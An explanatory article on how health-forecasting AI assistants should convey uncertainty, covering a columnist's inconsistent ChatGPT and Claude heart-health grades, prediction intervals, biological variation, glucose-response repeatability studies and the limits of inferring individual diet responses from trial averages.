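# How health-forecasting assistants should communicate uncertainty in individual predictions

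## What these assistants predict, and what an individual prediction claims

A health-forecasting assistant is a computer system that predicts a person's future health measurements, or how those measurements will respond to a diet or habit, and tells that person the result. These measurements, called biomarkers, include blood pressure, weight, LDL cholesterol (the cholesterol in the particles that build up in artery walls) and HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months). All such predictions are uncertain, because bodies fluctuate, instruments make errors, and two people can respond differently to the same food. Hiding this uncertainty can frighten a healthy person or reassure a sick one, but an assistant that attaches too many warnings to every number isn't much use either. Deciding what to tell people requires some knowledge of laboratory medicine, statistics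 and psychology.

### One man's heart data, graded from F to B

*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, when OpenAI had opened it only to a waiting list. He connected it to ten years of his Apple Watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity. He got an F. When he objected, ChatGPT attributed the grade to a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data" and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. When he repeated the question several times, the grades ranged from F to B. Claude, Anthropic's rival assistant, first gave him a C, then grades from C to B- when he repeated the question.

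Fowler's doctor rejected the F outright and told him his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an additional fitness test to prove it. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless" and said the product wasn't ready to give any medical advice.

Topol objected partly to the data ChatGPT relied on. It had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, yet it relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. A proper VO2 max test requires a treadmill and a mask. Fowler's watch only estimates it, and independent researchers have found that its estimates can run low, by 13% on average. Fowler also noticed that his resting heart rate readings jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the device caused the change. ChatGPT still treated those readings as a sign of his health.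 In some conversations it lost track of his age and sex, or left out blood tests it had access to.

OpenAI replied that it could not replicate the swings. It added that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working to make its answers more stable. Anthropic attributed the swings to inherent variation in chatbots' outputs.

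This is one man's experience with an early version, and his column doesn't give the number of repeats, so it is a poor guide to how often the current product is wrong. But Fowler's heart did not change between questions, so the spread in grades from F to B came from the assistant. A user who asked only once would have seen one grade, with no sign that it could vary.

The letter also graded present health rather than forecasting future health. It had no unit or date, so no later measurement could have shown it to be right or wrong. The episode came closest to a forecast when Fowler asked at what age he might die, but both assistants declined to answer.

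### The systems in use by late 2026

Chat assistants that connect to medical records and wearables have by far the largest audience. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) described links to medical records, Apple Health and wellness apps such as MyFitnessPal. The general US launch followed on 23 July. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free plan and three paid plans could connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. ChatGPT could then compare a new lab result with earlier ones, summarise what had changed since the last appointment, or explore how sleep and exercise related to a person's routine. OpenAI did not list forecasting among these uses.

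The July version also no longer limited such conversations to the separate health area. More than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside it, so OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation, with permission. For example, ChatGPT can now consider a person's lab results when answering a question about what to cook.

The feature has kept growing. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* describes proactive updates, for instance when ChatGPT detects a new trend in someone's Apple Health data, and a more permissive default since September for people who newly connect their records. On 17 November, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) gave no release date for the Android version, but a week later Schwartz (2026) reported its release in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*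 (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Android version reads data from wearables through Google's Health Connect, and that Dots, OpenAI's proactive personal assistant, can use the same data for reminders and suggestions. The service is still available only in the United States.

Anthropic released Claude for Healthcare within days of ChatGPT Health's launch in January. Paying users can import data from Apple Health or Health Connect. The wearable makers Oura and WHOOP have their own digital coaches. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research design that the company does not offer as a product. The design divides the work among three cooperating programs: one analyses the person's data, one supplies medical knowledge and one coaches.

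Both OpenAI and Anthropic insist that their assistants provide information, not diagnosis. This wording matters for regulation. Marty Makary, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration, said in January that his agency should "get out of the way as a regulator", but he made an exception for AI that makes "medical or clinical claims" without review. Courts may set different limits. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who blames ChatGPT's advice for delayed care of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. He wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe.

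A dedicated forecasting model computes a person's future measurements from the measurements it is given, whereas a chat assistant generates any number it gives as part of its text. The dedicated model has learned from the histories of many people whose later values its builders already knew. HealthFormer, which a later section examines, is a model of this kind. Topol told Fowler that reading long-term body data properly requires such a model, one that accounts for noise in the data and connects the data to people's eventual outcomes. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT Health has custom code to organise and contextualise health data, which may well help but is different from learning from outcomes.

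Other apps predict how far blood glucose will rise in the few hours after a meal, which the user enters or photographs. Some of these apps learn from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a worn sensor that estimates glucose every few minutes. A user who wears a CGM can check a prediction against the readings within hours, but a user without one may never learn whether it was right. Someone with a cholesterol forecast has to wait weeks or months for the next blood test to check it.

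These kinds can combine. If a chat assistant passes on a number from a dedicated model, the user sees only the assistant's sentence, which may omit any range the model gave with the number.

### Four questions that sound alike

People ask these systems at least four kinds of question about a biomarker, and some answers are stronger claims than others. The figures below are invented. LDL is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the usual American unit.

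| Question | A possible answer | What could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What is my level now? | "Your LDL is about 130." | A better measurement today |
| What will it be? | "In three months, about 128." | A measurement in three months |
| What will it be if I change my diet? | "On this diet, about 118." | A measurement tests the 118, but not the diet's part in it |
| What is my risk of disease? | "An 8% chance of a heart attack within ten years." | No single outcome, only a count over many people |

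Even the first is an estimate, as with the watch's VO2 max. The second also depends on the usually unstated condition that the person's life continues much as before.

Answering the third question requires a causal claim. *Y*(diet) is the woman's LDL in three months if she changes her diet, and *Y*(usual) is her LDL on the same day if she does not. The effect of the diet on her is *Y*(diet) − *Y*(usual), here 118 − 128 = −10. Only one of these two values can ever be measured, because she will either change her diet or not. If she changes it and her LDL is 118, the forecast of her level was right, but the result doesn't show whether she would have reached 118 anyway. An assistant can therefore have a good record on the second question and still answer the third poorly.

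The fourth concerns an event that either happens or doesn't. If a person is told their risk of a heart attack is 8%, neither having one nor staying well would show that the figure was wrong.

Users don't separate these, and they have no reason to. Heydari and colleagues gathered 1,370 questions from Google Search, the Gemini chatbot, a Fitbit forum and a prototype assistant, and sorted what people wanted into general knowledge, insights from their own data, wellness advice, and symptoms. Forecasting has no category of its own but appears within the others. "Is a blood pressure of 137 over 83 fine?" is about the present, but it implies a question about risk. "To improve my sleep score, what time should I go to bed?" is a request for advice, but any answer predicts how a different bedtime would affect one person's sleep. One of OpenAI's launch illustrations shows ChatGPT recommending a 25-minute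 brisk walk after dinner based on the user's recent activity. This also implies a prediction, that the walk will do some good, but it can't be checked because it doesn't include a number.

Published tests of these assistants have mostly measured things other than the accuracy of their predictions. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic scenarios and scoring guides for qualities such as accuracy, safety, communication and completeness. Ashley Alexander, its vice president for health products, told reporters that the latest GPT-5 models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid doing so needlessly 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare. Heydari and colleagues ran ten evaluations of analysis plans, computer code, medical reasoning and coaching, using more than 1,100 hours of human effort. These are sensible tests for an adviser,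 but none of the ten compares a predicted measurement with the later result, and OpenAI described no such comparison at launch.

### What a forecast asserts

The terms for such comparisons come from statistics, and the case of the woman in the table can illustrate all of them. Her assistant has forecast an LDL of 128 in three months. This is a point forecast, a prediction given as a single number. It will almost certainly not match the laboratory result exactly, which may well be 121 or 134, and it doesn't indicate how large the error is likely to be.

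A prediction interval fixes that by giving a range that should contain her next measured value with a stated probability. Suppose the assistant's errors for people like her follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 15 mg/dL. The middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the 80% interval is 128 ± 1.28 × 15, or about 109 to 147 mg/dL. A 95% interval uses 1.96 standard deviations and runs from about 99 to 157 mg/dL. The assistant can honestly report either range, but the range means very little without its probability.

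This range differs from the range for an average, though the two are easy to confuse. If the assistant learned from 400 people like her, whose values scattered around 128 with the same standard deviation of 15, the 80% range for their average would be 1.28 × 15/√400, or about 1 mg/dL either way. The range for her own next value would still be 19 either way. An assistant that gave her the narrow range would understate the uncertainty about her own value, because that range describes only the group's average.

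A probability measures how likely a particular event is. Suppose she mostly wants to know whether her LDL will be above 140. On the same bell curve, the chance is about 21%. This is the same forecast in another form, and it may be more useful if she and her doctor have agreed to act at 140.

An assistant is calibrated if the things it predicts happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it tells 1,000 people that they each have a 21% chance of exceeding some level, about 210 of them should exceed it. If it gives 1,000 separate 80% intervals, about 800 should contain the value that the laboratory later reports. The share that do is called the coverage. If only 600 did, the coverage would be 60% and the assistant would be overconfident, however careful its wording. But calibration describes a long run of forecasts, and it guarantees less about any one person's prediction than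 it seems to, as a later section explains.

The last distinction is between two sources of the 15. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome. If the woman gives blood on two Mondays in a row and changes nothing in between, the two results will still differ. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the best model, here the best model of her. The assistant may have seen one old test result and have to guess how her usual level compares with that of the 400 others. More tests would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric.

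When the two sources are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. If chance contributes a standard deviation of 12 and ignorance one of 9, the total is √(12² + 9²) = √(144 + 81) = 15. If the assistant learned everything about her usual level, the 9 would fall to zero and the 80% interval would narrow from ±19 to about ±15, which is as narrow as any model could make it. The 12 is made up for the example, but researchers can find the real figure for a given biomarker by testing the same people repeatedly while nothing else changes.

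## How much a person's measurements vary when nothing has changed

Two LDL results from a person who has changed nothing differ for two reasons. Analytical variation comes from the instrument, the chemicals and the handling of the sample, and would appear even if a laboratory measured one tube of blood twice. The amount of LDL in the person's blood also fluctuates around its usual level, and this variation is usually larger.

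Researchers separate biological variation from measurement error by drawing blood from healthy volunteers several times over some weeks and testing each sample twice. The difference between two tests of the same sample shows the measurement error. They subtract the variance of that error from the total variance in a person's results over time to get the biological variance. "Within-person variation" can mean the whole spread of one person's repeated measurements when nothing relevant has changed, but laboratory formulas use the term for the biological part alone.

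Both parts usually appear as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Suppose LDL has an analytical variation (CVA) of 3% and a within-person variation (CVI) of 8%. Variances add, so a single reading has a total CV of √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5%. At an LDL of 128 mg/dL, that is about 11 mg/dL, close to the invented 12 in the earlier example.

### The reference change value

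People mostly want to know whether a number has changed, and a change involves two noisy readings. The variance of the difference is twice the variance of one reading, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. On a bell curve, 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero if nothing has really changed. Multiplying 1.96 by √2 gives 2.77, and so:

reference change value = 2.77 × √(CVA² + CVI²)

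For LDL this is 2.77 × 8.5%, or about 24%. Noise alone would cause a larger change, up or down, in only about 1 in 20 pairs of readings.

The woman whose usual LDL is 128 would therefore need a second reading below about 98 or above about 158 to distinguish the change from normal variation. Her assistant forecast that a diet would lower her LDL by 10. If the diet did exactly that, the difference between one test before and one after would still fall within normal variation about nine times in ten, and the second reading would be higher than the first about one time in four.

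Averaging several blood tests before the diet and the same number after divides the threshold by the square root of that number, so she would need about nine of each to bring it down to 10 mg/dL. Even then, if her true fall were exactly 10 mg/dL, the measured fall would cross the threshold only half the time.

Some biomarkers are much steadier than others. The inputs in this table are illustrative round numbers, roughly typical in size. An assistant should take CVI from a source such as the biological variation database of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, and CVA from the laboratory that ran the test.

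| Test | CVA | CVI | Reference change value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 2% | 1.5% | 7% | 0.4 points from a level of 5.7% |
| Fasting glucose | 2% | 5% | 15% | 14 mg/dL from 95 |
| LDL cholesterol | 3% | 8% | 24% | 30 mg/dL from 128 |
| Triglycerides | 3% | 20% | 56% | 67 mg/dL from 120 |

HbA1c is steady because it is an average over months. Triglycerides, the main form of fat in the blood, respond to recent meals and alcohol. The formula is only approximate for triglycerides because readings rise further above a person's usual level than they fall below it. The same inputs on a logarithmic scale give limits of a 74% rise or a 43% fall.

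An assistant that congratulates someone on a 9% fall in LDL is claiming more than two blood tests can support. A change smaller than the reference change value may be real or may be ordinary variation. The published CVI is a typical figure for volunteers, and any one person's measurements may vary more or less than that.

### The same meal a week apart

Apps that give dietary advice from CGM readings depend on a person's glucose response to the same meal being fairly stable from week to week. Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Imprecision nutrition?*, using data from two feeding studies at the US National Institutes of Health in which 30 adults without diabetes lived on a research ward. They compared 1,189 responses to duplicate meals served about a week apart.

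An earlier preprint with the same main title, by Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2023), describes the conditions in more detail. Each participant spent two weeks on each of two diets. The menu repeated after seven days, with meals in a fixed order and at similar times. One study compared a plant-based low-fat diet with an animal-based ketogenic one (very low in carbohydrate), and the other compared ultra-processed with unprocessed food. Participants ate as much as they liked, and staff weighed the food before and after meals. Some participants wore both an Abbott Freestyle Libre Pro and a Dexcom G4 Platinum, while others wore only the Dexcom.

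For each meal the researchers calculated the incremental area under the glucose curve over two hours, which they expressed as an average rise above the starting level. For scale, a standard glucose drink produced an average rise of about 40 mg/dL in the preprint. The journal version reports these results for ordinary meals:

| | Abbott | Dexcom |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second serving | 0.46 | 0.45 |
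| Intraclass correlation | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Average difference between servings (mg/dL) | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| 95% limits of agreement (mg/dL) | −29.8 to 28.4 | −29.4 to 32.1 |
| Standard deviation, same meal repeated (mg/dL) | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Standard deviation, different meals in week 1 (mg/dL) | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Standard deviation, different meals in week 2 (mg/dL) | 10.6 | 11.0 |

The limits of agreement are the range that should contain 95% of the differences between two servings of the same meal. They correspond to the reference change value, which gives a similar figure here (2.77 × 10.1 = 28 mg/dL). So a person's glucose could easily rise 25 mg/dL more after one serving than after the next serving of the same food, which is more than half the effect of the glucose drink. The average difference was close to zero, so the sensors did not generally read higher in one week than in the other.

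The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people, after adjusting for the meal. Researchers conventionally call a value below 0.5 poor.

The last three rows are the most awkward for personalised advice, because a person's responses to the same meal varied about as much as their responses to different meals. With the Abbott sensor, responses to the different meals of week 1 varied more than responses to the repeated meals (P = 0.01), but the other three comparisons showed no significant difference.

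"Different meals" has a narrow meaning here, though. In the preprint, the researchers compared each meal only with others of its type on the same diet, for example one ketogenic dinner with the other six, not with a plate of pasta. The result therefore means that the sensor could barely distinguish between broadly similar meals, which is the task of an app that ranks someone's usual breakfasts. It doesn't mean that a CGM can't tell low-carbohydrate food from high-carbohydrate food.

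In their preprint, Hengist and colleagues also looked for causes of the variation between servings. People could eat as much as they liked, so the two servings were not always equal, but the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only pairs within 100 kilocalories of each other, or only days with few snacks. Differences in starting glucose, carbohydrate, snacks, exercise and eating speed together explained at most 25% of the variation. Most of that came from starting glucose, which is subtracted from every later reading, so any error in it affects the whole result. When the researchers used total glucose instead of the rise, the measured behaviours explained only 3 to 4%.

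Participants also gave blood from a vein during glucose-drink and test-meal sessions while wearing the sensors. The sensor readings differed from the blood measurements by at least as much as the responses to two servings of the same meal differed from each other, which suggests that sensor error contributes to the variation. The preprint presents this comparison with caution because each person had few such sessions.

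This variation occurred on a ward with controlled menus and mealtimes. At home, differences in sleep, exercise and earlier meals would probably add more. Hengist and colleagues suggest that unreliable responses may help explain why trials of personalised diets, covered in the next section, have had modest results.

### How many repeats a comparison needs

Suppose someone wants to know which of two breakfasts raises their glucose less, and eats each one *n* times. With a standard deviation of 10.1 mg/dL for repeats, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two averages is:

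1.96 × 10.1 × √(2/*n*)

If a person eats each breakfast once, the margin is 28 mg/dL. Eating each one twice reduces it to 20, four times to 14 and eight times to just under 10. Estimating the difference to within 10 mg/dL therefore takes about 16 breakfasts, eight of each. A margin of 5 would take 32 of each. With the Dexcom figure of 11.2, a margin of 10 takes ten of each instead of eight.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and average out to zero, which may be optimistic. Hutchins, Betts and colleagues compared a CGM with finger-prick blood samples in 15 healthy people over seven laboratory visits (*Continuous glucose monitor overestimates glycemia*). The sensor read too high, by an amount that varied with the test food or drink and with the person. If a sensor exaggerates the effect of one breakfast more than another, eating each of them eight times will make the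 estimated difference more precise but won't correct that error.

An app could reduce the burden by using data from other people and the carbohydrate content of the meal. But it can't honestly present one earlier reading as the person's known response. If it based its prediction for the next serving on that reading alone, the 80% interval would extend about 18 mg/dL in each direction. *Adaptive Precision Nutrition* (2026) uses a hypothetical pair of test meals to show that two similar readings don't prove the response is stable either.

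### Why extreme readings move back towards the average

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low reading to be followed by a more ordinary one. The repeated meals show this, although these figures appear only in Hengist and colleagues' preprint. With the Abbott sensor, the lowest third of responses in week 1 averaged 93% below the mean of all meals. Responses to the same meals in week 2 averaged 48% below it. The highest third went from 99% above the mean to 59% above.

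Nothing about the meals had changed. Some of them were in the lowest third because they really raise glucose very little, and others because of a lucky reading, perhaps after a brief high at the start of the meal. Only the first reason carries over to the following week. If the readings are about equally spread in both weeks, the expected second reading is:

average + *r* × (first reading − average)

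where *r* is the correlation between the two readings. The preprint's correlation for the Abbott sensor was 0.47, so meals 93% below average in week 1 should be about 44% below in week 2. The observed figure was 48%. For the Dexcom, with a correlation of 0.43, the formula turns 123% below average into 53%, and the observed figure was 49%. (A figure can exceed 100% because glucose sometimes fell below its starting level.)

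With the Abbott sensor, about half of the apparent advantage remained, so the week 1 readings had some value. With the Dexcom, about 40% remained, but some of that must come from the ketogenic meals, which raised glucose very little in everyone. One could have predicted such low responses from a nutrition label, without a sensor. These meals don't affect the Abbott figures because people in the ketogenic study wore only the Dexcom.

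People with a high blood test result tend to get a lower one next time, even if nothing has changed. In a hypothetical population, LDL averages 120 mg/dL, people's usual levels have a standard deviation of 30, and each person's readings vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 11. The correlation between two tests is then 30²/(30² + 11²), or 0.88. People who test at 180 will average about 173 next time if they do nothing. Those who start a diet after testing at 180 will tend to credit the diet with that 7 mg/dL drop.

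Regression to the mean is a particular problem for assistants that alert people to unusual readings. These readings are the most likely to contain a large chance error, so the next reading will tend to improve whether or not the assistant's advice helped. A system that learned from such cases without allowing for regression to the mean would rate its advice as effective even if the advice did nothing.

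### Why other studies look more reassuring

The main evidence in favour of CGMs comes from PREDICT 1, a large study of responses to food. For *Validity of continuous glucose monitoring for categorizing glycemic responses to diet* (Merino, Linenberg and colleagues, 2022), 394 of the study's participants wore a sensor on each arm for up to 14 days. Several of the researchers worked for ZOE, a company that sells personalised nutrition advice.

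Among the 360 people who wore two Abbott sensors, the typical coefficient of variation (CV) between the two readings of the same standardised meal was 3.7%, compared with 12.5% among the 34 people who wore one Abbott and one Dexcom. Each person's meals also ranked in mostly the same order on both sensors, with a score of 0.87 for two Abbott sensors and 0.68 for mixed pairs, where 1 means identical order.

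These figures come from two sensors measuring the same meal at the same time. Merino and colleagues also reported how much results varied when participants had the same plain glucose drink on different days after an overnight fast. The CV was 29.5%, even with sensors of the same brand. Measured as variance, the disagreement between two Abbott sensors is less than 2% of that day-to-day variation. PREDICT 1 is therefore less at odds with the ward studies than its headline result suggests, because agreement between two sensors today doesn't show what either will record next week.

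Close agreement between two sensors of the same brand doesn't prove that they are accurate, either. They use the same chemistry and software, so both can be wrong in the same way. This may be why sensors that agree well with each other still disagreed with blood samples on the NIH ward.

Other studies do find stable personal patterns. *Individual variations in glycemic responses to carbohydrates and underlying metabolic physiology* (2025), in Nature Medicine, describes 55 people who ate each of seven carbohydrate meals more than once. Rice raised glucose most overall, but people differed. Those who reacted most strongly to potatoes tended to be insulin resistant, meaning that their tissues responded weakly to insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose. Those who reacted most to grapes tended to be insulin sensitive. Random variation would not match separate metabolic tests in this way, so at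 least part of the response is specific to the person. But a real pattern found across 55 people with repeated tests may not be visible in a single reading from one person.

In *Glucotypes reveal new patterns of glucose dysregulation*, from 2018, 30 people ate three standard breakfasts twice each. One person's glucose responses to the same breakfast had an average correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.4 between different people. The paper describes this as good reproducibility. The difference was statistically very clear but small, so a person's own earlier response was only slightly more informative than a stranger's.

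Glucose after everyday meals shows a similar pattern. *Within-person modeling of postprandial glucose using multimodal wearable data* (Liang, 2026) analysed 485 ordinary meals from ten people and found that only about 8% of the variance in peak glucose was between people, though ten people are too few to estimate that share precisely. The rest was between meals eaten by the same person, which differed in content as well as by chance. Carbohydrate had a large effect, with a meal one standard deviation above a person's usual carbohydrate intake raising the peak by about 13 mg/dL.

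The range of foods in a study also affects how reliable a sensor appears. Reliability is the share of all variation that comes from true differences, so it depends on how different the meals are as well as on the noise. Suppose the noise from the sensor and the body has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. If the true responses to a set of similar dinners have a standard deviation of 5, reliability is 5²/(5² + 10²), or 0.2. If the meals range from a glucose drink to a high-fat muffin and the true responses have a standard deviation of 20, reliability rises to 0.8, even though the noise is the same. The standardised meals in PREDICT 1 contained 28 to 95 grams of carbohydrate. They were also simple, fixed portions, whereas people on the NIH ward could eat the parts of a mixed meal in any order and leave some of it. The order of foods alone can change the glucose response.

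Repeatability also depends on the measure used. *Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology*, a review from August 2026, reports that average glucose after a meal repeats well from day to day, while the incremental area, which counts only the rise above the starting level, repeats less well. The NIH data show the same pattern, at least for the Abbott sensor. In the preprint, that sensor's intraclass correlation was 0.31 for the rise and 0.57 for total glucose. But total glucose includes the starting level, and some people run higher all day, which can make the measure very repeatable even if it is of little use for choosing between two lunches.

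RepEAT, a study at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, should settle more of this. *Are postprandial glucose responses sufficiently person-specific to use in personalized dietary advice?* (Daanje, Siebelink and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. Participants ate a controlled diet for nine weeks, following the same three-week menu three times. They ate each test food at least three times, on the same weekday and at the same hour, and could not see their glucose readings. Of the 63 who enrolled, 53 finished. They were aged 45 to 75 with a body mass index of 25 to 40, which made them older and mostly heavier than the NIH volunteers, and more like the people doctors worry about. No results paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

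## From trial averages to one person's response

Most of what an assistant can know about a diet comes from trials, and a trial's main result is an average effect, the mean change the diet causes across its participants. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to a new diet or their usual one, and after three months LDL has fallen by 10 mg/dL more in the new-diet group. Chance aside, the diet caused that difference, because random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects. But the woman from the earlier example, whose LDL is 128, wants to know her individual response, the change the diet would cause in her.

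An average effect of −10 fits many patterns of individual response. LDL might fall by 10 in everyone. It might fall by 20 in half the people and stay the same in the rest, or fall by 30 in half and rise by 10 in the rest. We can't distinguish these patterns from the trial, because each person followed only one of the diets.

### Why a spread of changes proves little

Suppose a chart of every participant's change in LDL shows that the changes in the diet group follow a bell curve, with an average of −10 and a standard deviation (SD) of 18. LDL then rises in 29% of these people and falls by more than 28 in another 16%. These changes alone don't show that the people in the first group are non-responders or that those in the second are strong responders.

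But LDL also changes in the control group. Suppose these changes average zero with an SD of 17 mg/dL. Then 28% of the controls improve by at least 10 mg/dL without the diet. Most of this spread is ordinary variation between two readings, which has an SD of about 15, and the rest comes from drift in people's habits and health over three months.

The controls show how much LDL would have varied in the diet group without the diet. If individual responses are independent of that variation, the variances add, and subtraction gives the part due to the diet:

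SD of individual response = √(SD of change in treated² − SD of change in controls²)

Here the standard deviation of individual responses is √(18² − 17²) = √(324 − 289) = √35, or about 6 mg/dL. So 95% of individual responses would lie between a fall of 22 mg/dL and a rise of 2 mg/dL. The diet would raise LDL in about one person in 20, even though 29% of people had higher readings.

The formula can also reveal large differences. *A Statistical Framework to Interpret Individual Response to Intervention* applies it to a hypothetical study of carnosine, a compound stored in muscle, in which changes have an SD of 5.22 in the treated group and 1.24 in the controls. The result is 5.07, so nearly all the spread in the treated group comes from the treatment.

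But when the two SDs are close, the estimate is very imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the LDL example runs from zero to about 12 mg/dL. The trial would need roughly 1,200 people per group to distinguish an SD of 6 from no difference in response between people, and few diet trials are that large.

The result also depends on assumptions, which *An appraisal of the SDIR as an estimate of true individual differences* examines for exercise trials. If the diet works best in people whose LDL would otherwise have risen most, it narrows the spread of LDL changes. The treated group can then vary less than the controls even though people respond differently, and the formula fails. The 6 could also overstate how much people's bodies differ in their response, because some of it may reflect who stuck to the diet. In the results, a person who ignores the diet looks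 the same as one whose body doesn't respond to it.

*Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of published trials, found that in most of them, treatment barely changed the spread of outcomes or even reduced it. It concluded that it is reasonable to assume a constant effect in most of these trials, though an unchanged spread doesn't prove this because of the problem with the extremes. It adds that people may still need different decisions when the effect is the same for everyone, because they weigh benefits, harms and costs differently. An assistant can therefore tailor its advice to what a person cares about without claiming special knowledge of their biology.

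### Senn's case against "responders"

The statistician Stephen Senn has argued for years that what medical researchers take for personal responses to treatment is mostly random variation. His *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (2018) describes a trial that gave 71 patients two doses of the same drug. Twenty "responded" to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher dose. But eight of the 28 who responded to the lower dose did not respond to the higher one, which is not how drugs are known to work. The likeliest explanation is that patients' responses varied from one occasion to the next rather than reflecting a lasting trait. If the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers might easily have decided that the eight were suited to one drug and the 14 to the other.

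Senn also gives the example of a trial in which 50% of people with a tension headache are free of pain two hours after a placebo, and 60% after paracetamol. Paracetamol might work for everyone 60% of the time, or it might work every time for 60% of people. Both would produce the same trial result, but someone whose headache persisted after taking paracetamol should take it again next time in the first case and try something else in the second.

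He is also wary of judging a treatment by the change from a person's starting level, because regression to the mean can produce that change on its own. Health apps make this comparison whenever they show a "before" and an "after".

Senn makes an exception for cancer drugs that researchers test in patients with a genetic defect chosen in advance. He objects to the default assumption, common in research on chronic conditions, that differences in outcome reflect stable differences between people. In an earlier paper, *Mastering variation* (2016), he concluded that the belief in a strong personal element in response to treatment lacks sound statistical evidence. Such an element may still exist, and Senn proposes running trials that could detect it.

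### Evidence that some differences last

There is good evidence that at least some differences in how people respond to food are real. PREDICT 1, the study of 1,002 twins and unrelated adults that also supplied the sensor comparisons in the previous section, found large differences between people in how glucose, insulin and triglycerides changed after identical meals. Marino, Del Bo' and Mena (2026), in *Personalized nutrition*, report that genes contributed to these differences, by an amount that depended on the biomarker and the method of estimation. Habitual diet and gut bacteria also contributed. If the differences were only measurement noise, they would not be related to people's genes or gut bacteria.

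However, an app that ranks foods for each person is useful only if the order differs between people. If one man's glucose rises steeply after every food, he differs from his neighbour, but the same foods are still the worst for both. *Adaptive Precision Nutrition* describes an analysis by Della Corte and colleagues of glucose tests in 382 healthy adults. They predicted each person's response to a food from only that person's response to plain glucose and the food's average glycaemic index (how far it raises glucose in people generally). The predictions were as close to the measured responses as repeat tests are to each other. On that evidence, a standard table of foods would serve most people about as well as a personal ranking. The study of potatoes and grapes described earlier suggests otherwise, because people with different metabolisms reacted most strongly to different foods.

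The most direct way to settle such questions is to give the same people both the food and a comparison more than once. Gonzalez, Lolli and colleagues (2024) did this with 12 healthy young men in *Are there interindividual differences in the reactive hypoglycaemia response to breakfast?*. Each man ate oats with milk on two laboratory visits and continued fasting on two others, in random order. The researchers subtracted a fasting result from each breakfast result, which gave two independent estimates of each man's response.

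For insulin, the two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation above 0.5. The SD of individual response was 11 pmol/L, with a 95% interval of 5 to 16. The researchers had set 6 pmol/L as the smallest difference that matters, so the men's insulin responses differed in a lasting way. But everyone ate the same 444-kilocalorie bowl, and Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the difference may partly reflect how much carbohydrate each man got relative to his size. For glucose two hours after breakfast, the estimated SD was zero. With only 12 men, though, the interval reached 0.5 mmol/L (9 mg/dL), the difference the researchers considered important, so the study can't rule out an important difference in glucose response.

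Marino and colleagues think there is relatively strong evidence that responses to food are measurable and stable. That seems generous given the results of the repeated meals on the NIH ward. The two sides mostly disagree about how much of the response is stable. The stable part is probably larger for insulin, or for glucose after very different foods, than for glucose after two similar dinners.

### From population data to a trial in one person

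Evidence about a diet varies in how directly it applies to one person. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, with invented LDL figures in mg/dL.

| Evidence | What an assistant can claim |
|---|---|
| Population association | "People who eat this way tend to have lower LDL." |
| Trial average | "This diet lowers LDL by about 10 on average." |
| Subgroup result | "In people whose LDL starts high, it lowers LDL by about 15 on average." |
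| Repeated crossover | "Responses to this diet differ, mostly between a fall of 22 and a rise of 2." |
| N-of-1 trial | "Over eight comparisons, your LDL averaged 24 lower on this diet, give or take 12." |

A population association comes from observing people who already live differently, so other differences between them may explain it. It may also not hold within a single person. People who exercise a lot tend to have lower blood pressure, yet everyone's blood pressure rises during exercise. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have practiced more, but each typist makes more errors when typing faster.

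Fisher and colleagues measured how common such mismatches are, using six published datasets in which people had answered surveys or worn heart monitors many times. They calculated each correlation both across people at one moment and within one person over time. In the first dataset, depressed mood and worry had an average correlation of 0.71 across people but only 0.40 within a person. The within-person correlations had an SD of 0.22, so they ranged from about zero to above 0.8. With about 130 surveys per person, chance error would account for an SD of only about 0.07. Across all the datasets, correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between repeated measurements of the group.

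Most of these data concern mood, and none concern diet. The only pair of physiological measures was heart rate and the way it varies with breathing. Their average correlation was nearly the same within people (−0.35) as across them (−0.39), so the group result was a good guide to the typical person. But individuals again varied widely, which made the group result a poor guide to any particular person.

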